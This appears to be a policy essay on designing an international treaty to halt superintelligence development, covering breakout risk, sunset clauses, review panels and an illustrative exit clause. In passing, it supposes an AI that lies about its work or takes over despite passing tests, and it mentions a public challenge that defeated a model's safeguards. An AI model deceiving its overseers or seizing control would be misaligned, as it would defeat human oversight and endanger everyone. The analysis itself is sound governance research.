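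A collapse in 2033 would therefore make the explosion about 25 (5²) times faster, and one in 2040 would make it roughly 600 (5⁴) times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. These figures extrapolate very far from a rough rule, and some steps might not speed up so much. But even if the 2040 speedup were 30 times instead of 600, governments would have less than two weeks to react.

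Software would accumulate too. Plan A requires companies to publish their algorithms, including those that regulators then ban as too dangerous. A country that broke the deal could start using all the banned methods immediately. By the late 2030s, many companies and countries would have enough chips to try this. Each would have to worry that another might move first, which would make the deal less stable and its collapse more dangerous.

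How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the deal. If an ordinary race already had a 99% chance of killing everyone, speeding it up could hardly make things worse. If the risk was only 10%, because a shortage of chips would have prevented an intelligence explosion, then building the chips could create that danger. MIRI thinks the risk is much closer to 99% than to 10%, so it has less reason than most to be deterred by Davidson's argument.

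### Would a government really destroy the chips?

Plan A tries to solve the problem by putting each country's new data centres within its rival's reach, so that both lose their chips if the deal fails. Davidson doubts that governments would detect a violation and act on it within days, and he doubts even more that they would want to.

If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres, but would then expect to lose its own. The factories and robots that could quickly rebuild them would also have to be destroyed, and by the late 2030s those would make up most of the physical economy. China would also end up weaker relative to the United States. In 2040 it would go from having a bit more than half as much computing power as the United States to only about a tenth as much, if both sides went back to the chips they had kept in storage. Nuclear deterrence works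 because neither side wants to start mutual destruction, but here that reluctance would protect the country that broke the deal.

Davidson suggests that governments could have highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. That would remove the reluctance to strike, but also the chance for somebody to notice a false alarm.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* defends the arrangement by arguing that owners would destroy their own chips before a rival could seize them, so nobody would have to drop any bombs. Friedman thinks that if data centres are vulnerable, a government could be tempted to strike first or to destroy everything in a panic. Both outcomes seem possible, and it would be hard to tell which is more likely without a real crisis.

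Davidson would instead start by banning new chips and chip factories, while letting AI improve slowly through software. If that went badly, governments could build more chips later, but persuading them to give up chips they already had would be much harder. One drawback is that software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. Another is that developers would have fewer chips to spare for safer but less efficient designs, such as AIs that reason in readable text. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer overall. The AI Futures Project, in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, agrees that limiting computing power would have some advantages, including being easier to enforce.

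### MIRI's safeguards against a breakout

A breakout is an open attempt to build ASI in defiance of the treaty, and Scher and colleagues worry that it might succeed before anyone could stop it. Their main protection is to halt AI development well before it reaches a dangerous level. A country that broke out of MIRI's halt would start with roughly the AI that existed when the treaty took effect, whereas one that broke out of Plan A in the late 2030s would already have AIs as good as the best human experts. The limits on research would also leave fewer unused algorithms available.

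AI chips could still accumulate during a halt. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would track new chips, but companies could keep making them to run existing models. If the world's stock grew by only 25% a year, it would be 87 times as large after 20 years. By the AI Futures Project's rule, an intelligence explosion would then go more than 20 times faster. A country would first have to develop AIs good enough to start one, which might take years, though nobody knows how many.

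In the meantime, the rest of the coalition could respond with sanctions, sabotage or military strikes. Inspectors in the data centres would make it hard for a government to start a big training run unnoticed. Scher and colleagues also want engineers to develop tamper-resistant controls on the chips.

These safeguards would work best against a smaller country acting alone. If the United States broke out, only China could realistically stop it, and doing so would risk war between nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that strong verification would be enough when "accompanied by political will for enforcement", but the halt would most likely collapse because at least one of the two governments had lost that will. If both lost it at the same time, neither would act on what the inspectors found.

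Scher and colleagues considered getting rid of existing chips and the industry that makes them, which would give other countries far longer to stop a breakout. They decided against it so that people could keep the benefits of existing AI, but acknowledge that they may not have struck the best balance.

Destroying the chips would also make any hidden ones more valuable. One of Plan A's authors points out that a secret project with 100,000 chips would give a country little advantage in a world full of data centres, but might give it a real advantage if nearly all other chips had been destroyed.

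## Sunset clauses, scheduled reviews and expert panels

Treaty drafters can decide when governments consider ending a halt, who supplies the evidence, and what happens if governments disagree, though they can't make rival governments keep trusting each other. A sunset clause, under which the halt expires on a set date unless governments renew it, would address fears of a permanent ban, but it would also make the halt easier to end before anyone had solved alignment.

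### Who has proposed an end date?

Hardly anyone has named a long period for a halt. One exception is the campaign group ControlAI, whose plan *A Narrow Path* aims for a response to the risk of extinction that works "for at least 20 years". Countries would first pass laws to stop anyone from building ASI for that long, and then set up international institutions to keep the restrictions from collapsing. Scientists would then work out how to build powerful AI that stays under human control. The 20 years are a minimum, like the six months in the 2023 pause letter, and ControlAI's summary of the plan mentions no vote or expiry at the end of them. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, a campaign for national bans on superintelligence, gives no term.

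PauseAI (2024), a protest movement, would allow developers to train general AI more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee its safety. An international agency would approve large training runs and hold "periodic meetings" on the progress of safety research, but PauseAI doesn't specify how often these would happen or what participants could decide. If alignment turns out to be unsolvable, PauseAI would make the pause permanent. It would also require strong democratic control of any superintelligence, even a safe one.

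*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes the same ceiling that MIRI later chose, 10^24 operations. Governments would review the ceiling at least once a year, and an international agency could lift it on "compelling evidence" that the agency could build and deploy ASI safely. The agency would also do the research on controlling powerful AI, so it would be judging its own work. Lifting the ceiling wouldn't make ASI legal, because another paragraph bans human-level AI and ASI regardless of how much computation they use. Article I of MIRI's draft creates the same problem.

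*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would give a network of AI safety institutes the authority to pause development. Development would continue unless the institutes stopped it, so nobody would have to vote to end a general halt. This avoids the risk of a permanent ban but gives up the protection MIRI wants.

Finke's seems to be the only detailed proposal with a real sunset clause. The agreement would last five years, during which governments would set up a new organisation to work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. Those conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social upheaval, and the governments would have to accept them. If the governments couldn't agree on conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it.

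Finke's model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. Governments weren't yet sure enough to commit to specific emissions cuts, so they committed to research first. Finke would apply the restrictions from the start and leave only the exit conditions for later, because AI develops much faster than ozone depletion did. A few years under the halt would also show how the restrictions affected safety research, which would help people write better exit conditions.

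This would fix a weakness in MIRI's draft, which doesn't assign anyone to write exit conditions. But two governments that couldn't agree on the conditions might not agree on an extension either. The agreement "should end after 5 years", so without an extension it would presumably expire, whatever the danger.

### What happens when governments disagree?

A sunset clause lets either government end the halt, because both must agree to continue it. MIRI's draft instead requires both to agree before the halt ends, so either can keep it in place. Plan A has a similar default for its long pause, which can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, as Rodriguez and Cox explain.

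The choice of default can matter more than what the governments think. Suppose the United States and China each decide independently whether they want to continue the halt, and neither withdraws early.

| Chance that each government wants to continue | Halt continues under a sunset | Halt continues under unlimited duration |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 96% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 20% | 4% | 36% |

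If two governments each had an independent 80% chance of wanting to continue the halt at every decision, a halt that both had to renew would have a 17% chance of surviving four decisions (0.64⁴). A halt of unlimited duration that ended only if both wanted to end it would have an 85% chance (0.96⁴).

The gap between the two columns is the chance that the governments disagree. If both responded to the same evidence, they would disagree less often and the default would matter less. Good evidence about alignment would therefore make the voting rule less important, but governments would probably disagree most when the evidence was unclear.

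The option to withdraw also makes an unlimited halt less different from one with a sunset clause. A government that badly wanted to end an unlimited halt could leave, as Japan left the International Whaling Commission. Under MIRI's draft, it would have to give a year's notice and surrender its large chip clusters, and it would risk military strikes. A sunset clause would let it leave on the expiry date without breaking any rule or facing those penalties.

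MIRI's best argument for a halt of unlimited duration is that a short one could expire before anyone had solved alignment. Scher and colleagues warn that five years might not be enough, and if somebody built a misaligned ASI after the halt expired, a later vote could not undo it.

Repeated renewals would also suit MIRI's exit routes badly, because human augmentation takes 35 years even in the fast case. If governments could keep extending Finke's five-year agreement by two years at a time, they would have to renew it 15 times to cover that period. Even if each renewal had a 90% chance of success, the chance of all 15 succeeding would be only about 21%.

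One argument for a sunset clause is that it might make governments more willing to agree to a halt. A government that doubts the danger might sign for five years but refuse to give its rival a permanent veto over its AI industry. A sunset would also put the burden of persuasion on those who wanted to extend the halt, since officials would have to defend it in public and explain what it had achieved before it expired.

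But each government would also know that the other needed its vote to renew the halt, and it could demand trade concessions or silence about Taiwan in return. A halt with no end date gives the same opportunity to a government that blocks ending it, but the world would at least stay protected from ASI while they bargained.

### Preparing for the expiry date

Developers who expected a halt to expire would prepare for its end, and they could buy chips, reserve electricity and plan training runs without breaking the treaty. Finke warns that governments might have to offset these preparations by tightening the agreement, which would make it harder to enforce. Lobbyists would also know when to press for an end to the halt.

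If the world's stock of AI chips grew by 25% a year, it would triple in five years. Gan (2026) assumes in *Agreements Have a Clock* that computing power doubles every six months, which would multiply it about 1,000-fold in that time. A halt would probably slow this growth, but even a much smaller increase would make the first month after expiry dangerous.

Gan's model also shows how growing computing power could undermine a pause well before it was due to end. It covers a three-year pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower cheated on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have fewer ideas to copy as it got closer to the leader. If it cheated after a year of growth in computing power, it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years, only 5.7. The gap between the two countries' AIs would look the same until the follower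 cheated, but by the two-year mark the leader would have less than half as long to respond.

The model then asks whether inspections could still deter cheating. In Gan's example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if the two race. A cheat caught in time ends up in a race. If q is the chance of getting caught in time, cheating doesn't pay when:

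q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

So q has to be at least 32%. As the time available to respond shrinks, inspectors have to find violations faster to keep q that high, and faster inspections cost more. After 18.9 months, they cost more than either country gains from the pause. If inspections were half as expensive, they would be worth their cost until month 31.8, when too little of the pause would be left for a cheat to catch up. If they were twice as expensive, the agreement wouldn't be worth signing.

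These payoffs are invented, and Gan states that some of the values behind them are not guided by evidence, so the 18.9 months are not a forecast. The model also treats any overtaking as decisive, although in its main example the leader would still reach the final level of ability first. But the direction of the effect is plausible, and it matters for scheduling. MIRI's first review conference would take place after three years, when governments in Gan's example would no longer want to continue. Fixed intervals make little sense if the time to respond keeps shrinking. Either the reviews should become more frequent, or the treaty should limit the growth in computing power that makes them necessary.

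An end date reduces the incentive to cheat as it approaches. If the pause has four months left and a cheater needs six to catch up, the leader will restart before it is overtaken. In the final months, permitted preparation for the restart would probably be a bigger problem than secret violations.

Governments could soften the deadline by voting on renewal two years before it. They could also let the ceiling rise slowly after expiry, perhaps threefold each year, so that nobody gains much by being ready on the first day.

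### What happened to earlier sunsets?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons took effect in 1970 with a 25-year term. The United States and the Soviet Union had wanted it to be permanent, but countries such as Italy and West Germany were reluctant to give up nuclear weapons forever while others kept them. The compromise was a conference after 25 years, at which a majority of members would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The options did not include ending it immediately. In May 1995 the members extended it indefinitely, without a formal vote.

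Critics of a halt could cite this as a temporary treaty that became permanent at the first opportunity, but most members wanted it to continue, and the majority rule meant that no single country could end it. The countries without nuclear weapons used the deadline to win promises, including one to complete a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 1996. Negotiators finished the test ban that year, but it still hasn't entered into force. Once the extension was permanent, those countries had much less leverage to make the nuclear powers keep their commitments. A country that accepted an indefinite halt in return for a promise of serious alignment research could end up in the same position.

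New START shows how a sunset clause can fail. The treaty's first term ran until 5 February 2021. The Trump administration spent 2020 seeking new conditions for an extension, and Joe Biden took office 16 days before the deadline. He and Vladimir Putin extended the treaty for five years with two days left. If Trump had won re-election, the treaty might well have expired.

The treaty allowed no further extension, so continuing past 2026 would have required a new agreement. By then Russia had suspended its participation over the war in Ukraine, and inspectors had not visited since 2020. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing the treaty's numerical limits for another year, but the two governments reached no formal agreement and the treaty expired. A limit on extensions is meant to force a new negotiation, but it works only if relations are good enough to negotiate when the agreement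 is about to expire.

The USA PATRIOT Act is a domestic example with more varied results. Congress passed it six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It repeatedly renewed the other two, and a related power from 2004, for short periods. All three lapsed on 1 June 2015, and Congress restored them the next day with changes. They lapsed again in March 2020, and Congress has not renewed them.

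One of the provisions let the government demand business records. Congress renewed it in 2010 and 2011, when the public didn't know that the government was using it to collect the phone records of most Americans. Those renewals changed very little. After Edward Snowden revealed the bulk collection in 2013, reformers could use the next renewal deadline to press for change, and the 2015 law ended the bulk collection. A review of a halt could also fail for lack of information if the Coalition Technical Body (CTB) kept its test results secret.

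The legal scholar Jacob Gersen argues in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that temporary laws suit newly recognised risks, because lawmakers expect to learn more about the risk and can use what they learn when they decide whether to renew the law. Making a law temporary also means that its supporters have to assemble a majority to keep it, rather than its opponents having to assemble one to repeal it.

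Gersen's argument seems to favour a sunset because superintelligence is a newly recognised risk, but it is most convincing when lawmakers can repair a mistaken lapse. In 2015, Congress restored lapsed surveillance powers within a day. Governments could also restore a lapsed halt, unless somebody had already built ASI or hidden enough chips.

In *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), Sofia Ranchordás links a law's expiry to its evaluation. She also discusses experimental laws, which lawmakers try on a small scale for a limited time before deciding whether to apply them generally. An experimental law may be more useful for a halt than an ordinary sunset. Governments could let one guarded site train above the ceiling for two years, while keeping the ceiling everywhere else, and see whether the results matched researchers' predictions. The exemption would then expire by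 default, leaving the halt in force.

### Conferences, adjustments and scientific panels

MIRI's three-year conference could discuss ending the halt but not decide to end it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the treaty on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, would share power more widely. It sets up a 15-member council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. The council would try to reach consensus on changes to the computation limits, but if it hadn't after 24 hours, a majority of those voting could decide. With the minimum attendance of ten, six votes would be enough to raise the limits even if both the United States and China objected.

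Neither superpower would likely accept that. The same draft also makes the ban on ASI itself harder to end than MIRI's later version does, because a single member state, however small, could block an amendment that all the others wanted.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, has a better review system. At least every four years, governments reassess the controls using reports from three expert panels on ozone science, the environmental effects of ozone loss, and the available technology and its costs. Governments can then adjust the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. The adjustment binds every member without further ratification.

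The original treaty required developed countries to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 governments agreed to phase them out completely by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. They have reached these decisions by consensus, but the possibility of a vote presumably discourages a lone objector from holding out.

Most of the adjustments made the rules stricter, whereas a halt would need a procedure for loosening them. The closest parallel is the exemption process for methyl bromide, a pesticide that developed countries agreed to phase out by 2005, except for critical uses with no practical alternative. Governments applied for exemptions each year, technical experts assessed every application, and the members decided. For 2005, the United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of its earlier consumption. The exemptions shrank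 over the following decade as farmers adopted alternatives. Governments put a lot of pressure on the process, but the members never abandoned the limits as a whole.

The Montreal panels also had an easier job than a panel on ASI would have. Scientists could measure whether chlorine in the atmosphere was falling, but a panel on ASI would have no instrument for measuring alignment and would have to assess a system that nobody had built.

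The United Nations already has a scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. They write an annual report that summarises the evidence without recommending policies, and their remit excludes military AI.

The panel could help establish whether a scientific consensus exists, but it would be poorly suited to certifying that the conditions for ending a halt had been met. It has no right to inspect secret models or order tests. No country can have more than two members, so the United States and China together have at most four. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the first members, so an American president would be unlikely to rely on the panel's opinion in a matter of national security.

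### Choosing the judges and showing them the evidence

Finke considers appointing a council of AI safety experts that would have to approve any relaxation of the halt. Governments could ask the council to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. But governments might weigh the risks differently from the experts, or be more or less cautious, and they might refuse to sign a treaty that let the experts overrule them. Alternatively, governments could give the council a list of specific problems that developers would have to solve, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. This would narrow the council's task, but somebody would still have to show that solving the listed problems was enough.

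People would try to influence any test. Finke expects companies to try hard to satisfy the conditions on paper, and opponents of AI to spend money on keeping the agreement in force even after AI could be developed safely. Excluding everyone with an interest would exclude most people who understand the subject. The Montreal Protocol's technical panel includes experts from the affected industries and relies on disclosure of interests. For a halt, it would be reasonable to let company researchers give evidence but not vote, and to apply the same rule to the CTB's staff, whose jobs would depend on the restrictions.

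Giving the panel access to secrets might be harder than appointing its members. A panel that couldn't see the CTB's test results would have to rely on summaries by the body whose rules it was reviewing. But detailed results might reveal military secrets or ways to train better models. The members could see everything under strict confidentiality and publish their conclusions, their votes and any dissent. A dissenting member should also be able to ask for a further test without disclosing the secret that prompted the request.

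Public tests can find weaknesses that private ones miss. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for 3,000 hours in total without finding a way to obtain harmful answers on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A panel that had seen only the private test could have certified the safeguards in good faith.

Public consent is a separate question from safety, since even a perfectly safe ASI could transform people's lives in ways they didn't want. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a poll in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. The poll shows support for waiting, but not what people would accept once experts declared a system safe. That would depend on which experts they believed and who would control the system.

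Consent would also be hard to measure in China, where voters can't remove the government. Approval by both countries' legislatures would be easy to verify, but the Chinese legislature almost never rejects what the leadership proposes. Assemblies of randomly selected citizens in many countries could hear from both supporters and critics before giving an opinion. Their advice would be better informed than ordinary poll responses, though governments could ignore it.

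### An illustrative exit clause

The following clause is an illustration that nobody has proposed as treaty text. Its numbers are placeholders that negotiators would have to debate. For each of MIRI's four conditions, the clause sets a measure, a certifier, a default and a partial step, which is a limited relaxation governments could allow before lifting the whole halt.

| MIRI's condition | Measure | Certifier | If the two governments disagree | Partial step |
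|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of success in alignment research | Published predictions about 20 new models prove accurate over five years | Expert panel | The step goes ahead after 180 days | One guarded site may train models up to 3 × 10^24 operations for alignment research |
| Consensus that methods for aligning ASI work | 90% of a fixed group of researchers accept a specific safety case, and no serious objection remains untested | Expert panel, after a year of public criticism | The halt continues | The panel pays for experiments to settle the remaining objections |
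| Strong controls on misuse and proliferation | Nobody defeats the safeguards or steals the model weights in a six-month open challenge | Testers from both countries | The step goes ahead after 180 days | Regulators may approve larger specialised models for medicine |
| A cautious global project | Both governments have joined, and either can stop any training run | Inspectors from both countries | The halt continues | The project may train models up to 10^25 operations |

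The United States would name eight of the panel's 24 members, China would name eight, and the other member states would together name the remaining eight. A finding would need 15 votes, so the eight members named by one government couldn't block it by themselves. The panel would have to report every two years, even if it had no good news.

The default depends on how much damage a mistake could do. A threefold increase at one site roughly equals a year of past progress in algorithms, so it would go ahead unless both governments rejected it. Training at 10^25 operations would need both governments' consent. Building ASI would require all four conditions to be met, approval by both governments and their legislatures, and an amendment to Article I.

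Each partial step would expire after three years unless the panel certified it again, but the halt itself would have no expiry date. The useful part of a sunset clause, the regular obligation to justify a decision, would then apply to relaxing the halt rather than to continuing it. Inspectors would also have to lose their general veto over training runs at the research site. Otherwise, a government could block a certified step by refusing every run.

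MIRI might object that even a small relaxation isn't fully reversible, because researchers would remember what they learned by training a model even after inspectors deleted it. Keeping the work at one site would limit this danger but not remove it.

#### Real success

Suppose the halt begins in 2028 and alignment research goes well. In 2035 the panel certifies the record of predictions. The United States wants to open the research site, but China would rather wait. China's refusal would keep the site closed under MIRI's draft, but under this clause the site opens after 180 days and researchers begin testing their methods on slightly larger models.

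The open challenge succeeds in 2038, and both governments join the global project in 2041. In 2046 the project submits a safety case for an ASI. Critics find a serious gap, and researchers spend two years on experiments that close it. More than 90% of the fixed group then accept the case, and in 2050 both governments and their legislatures agree to proceed.

The halt would have lasted 22 years, slightly longer than the 10 or 20 years that MIRI's chief executive thought a treaty might hold. The clause would have produced evidence earlier, but it couldn't guarantee that the treaty would last long enough for anyone to use that evidence.

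#### False confidence

Suppose the alignment method works on every model researchers can test but would fail on an ASI. The predictions come true, and nearly all the researchers are convinced.

Say the officials had originally given the method a 50% chance of working. A method that works would meet all the measures 90% of the time, and one that fails only on an ASI would meet them 30% of the time. After the method has met them, the chance that it works is:

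(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

There is still a one in four chance that the ASI would be misaligned. For that chance to fall to 1%, methods that fail on an ASI would have to meet the measures less than 1% of the time. Nobody could confirm that rate, because nobody could safely try a range of bad methods on an ASI.

The partial steps would let the panel catch some mistakes. If the project's first model at 10^25 operations lied about its work far more often than researchers had predicted, the panel could refuse to renew the permission. But if the method didn't fail until a system was able to take over, the catastrophe would happen with official approval. Officials could demand stricter tests or wait for augmented researchers to check the work, but this would lengthen the halt. A simple sunset would protect even less, because the halt could expire while the chance of success was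 50% or lower.

#### Deadlock between the two powers

In the third case, the safety case passes in 2048, the United States wants to build ASI and China refuses. The clause could require China to publish its objection and describe the evidence that would change its mind. The panel would then have a year to look for that evidence.

This would help if China had found a technical problem, but it would achieve little if China's real fear was that the United States would control the ASI. Membership of the global project might reassure China, because China could then stop any training run, but that power might be worthless once the ASI existed. The two governments would need a separate agreement about who controlled the system and what it was for.

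It is hard to imagine the United States or China accepting a tiebreaker to end a deadlock on a question this important. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* asks, about Plan A, whether either would be happy to let other nations cast the deciding vote. Without a tiebreaker, the halt would continue, possibly for decades, while the research site and the medical models kept operating. People would lose less than if the deadlock froze everything, but the United States might still withdraw.

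A government could also cause a deadlock much earlier by refusing to name its panel members. The United States did something similar at the World Trade Organization. It blocked new appointments to the appeals body, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear a case. The clause could let panel members stay until their successors arrived. The first panel would have no predecessors, so both governments would have to name their members before the halt took effect.
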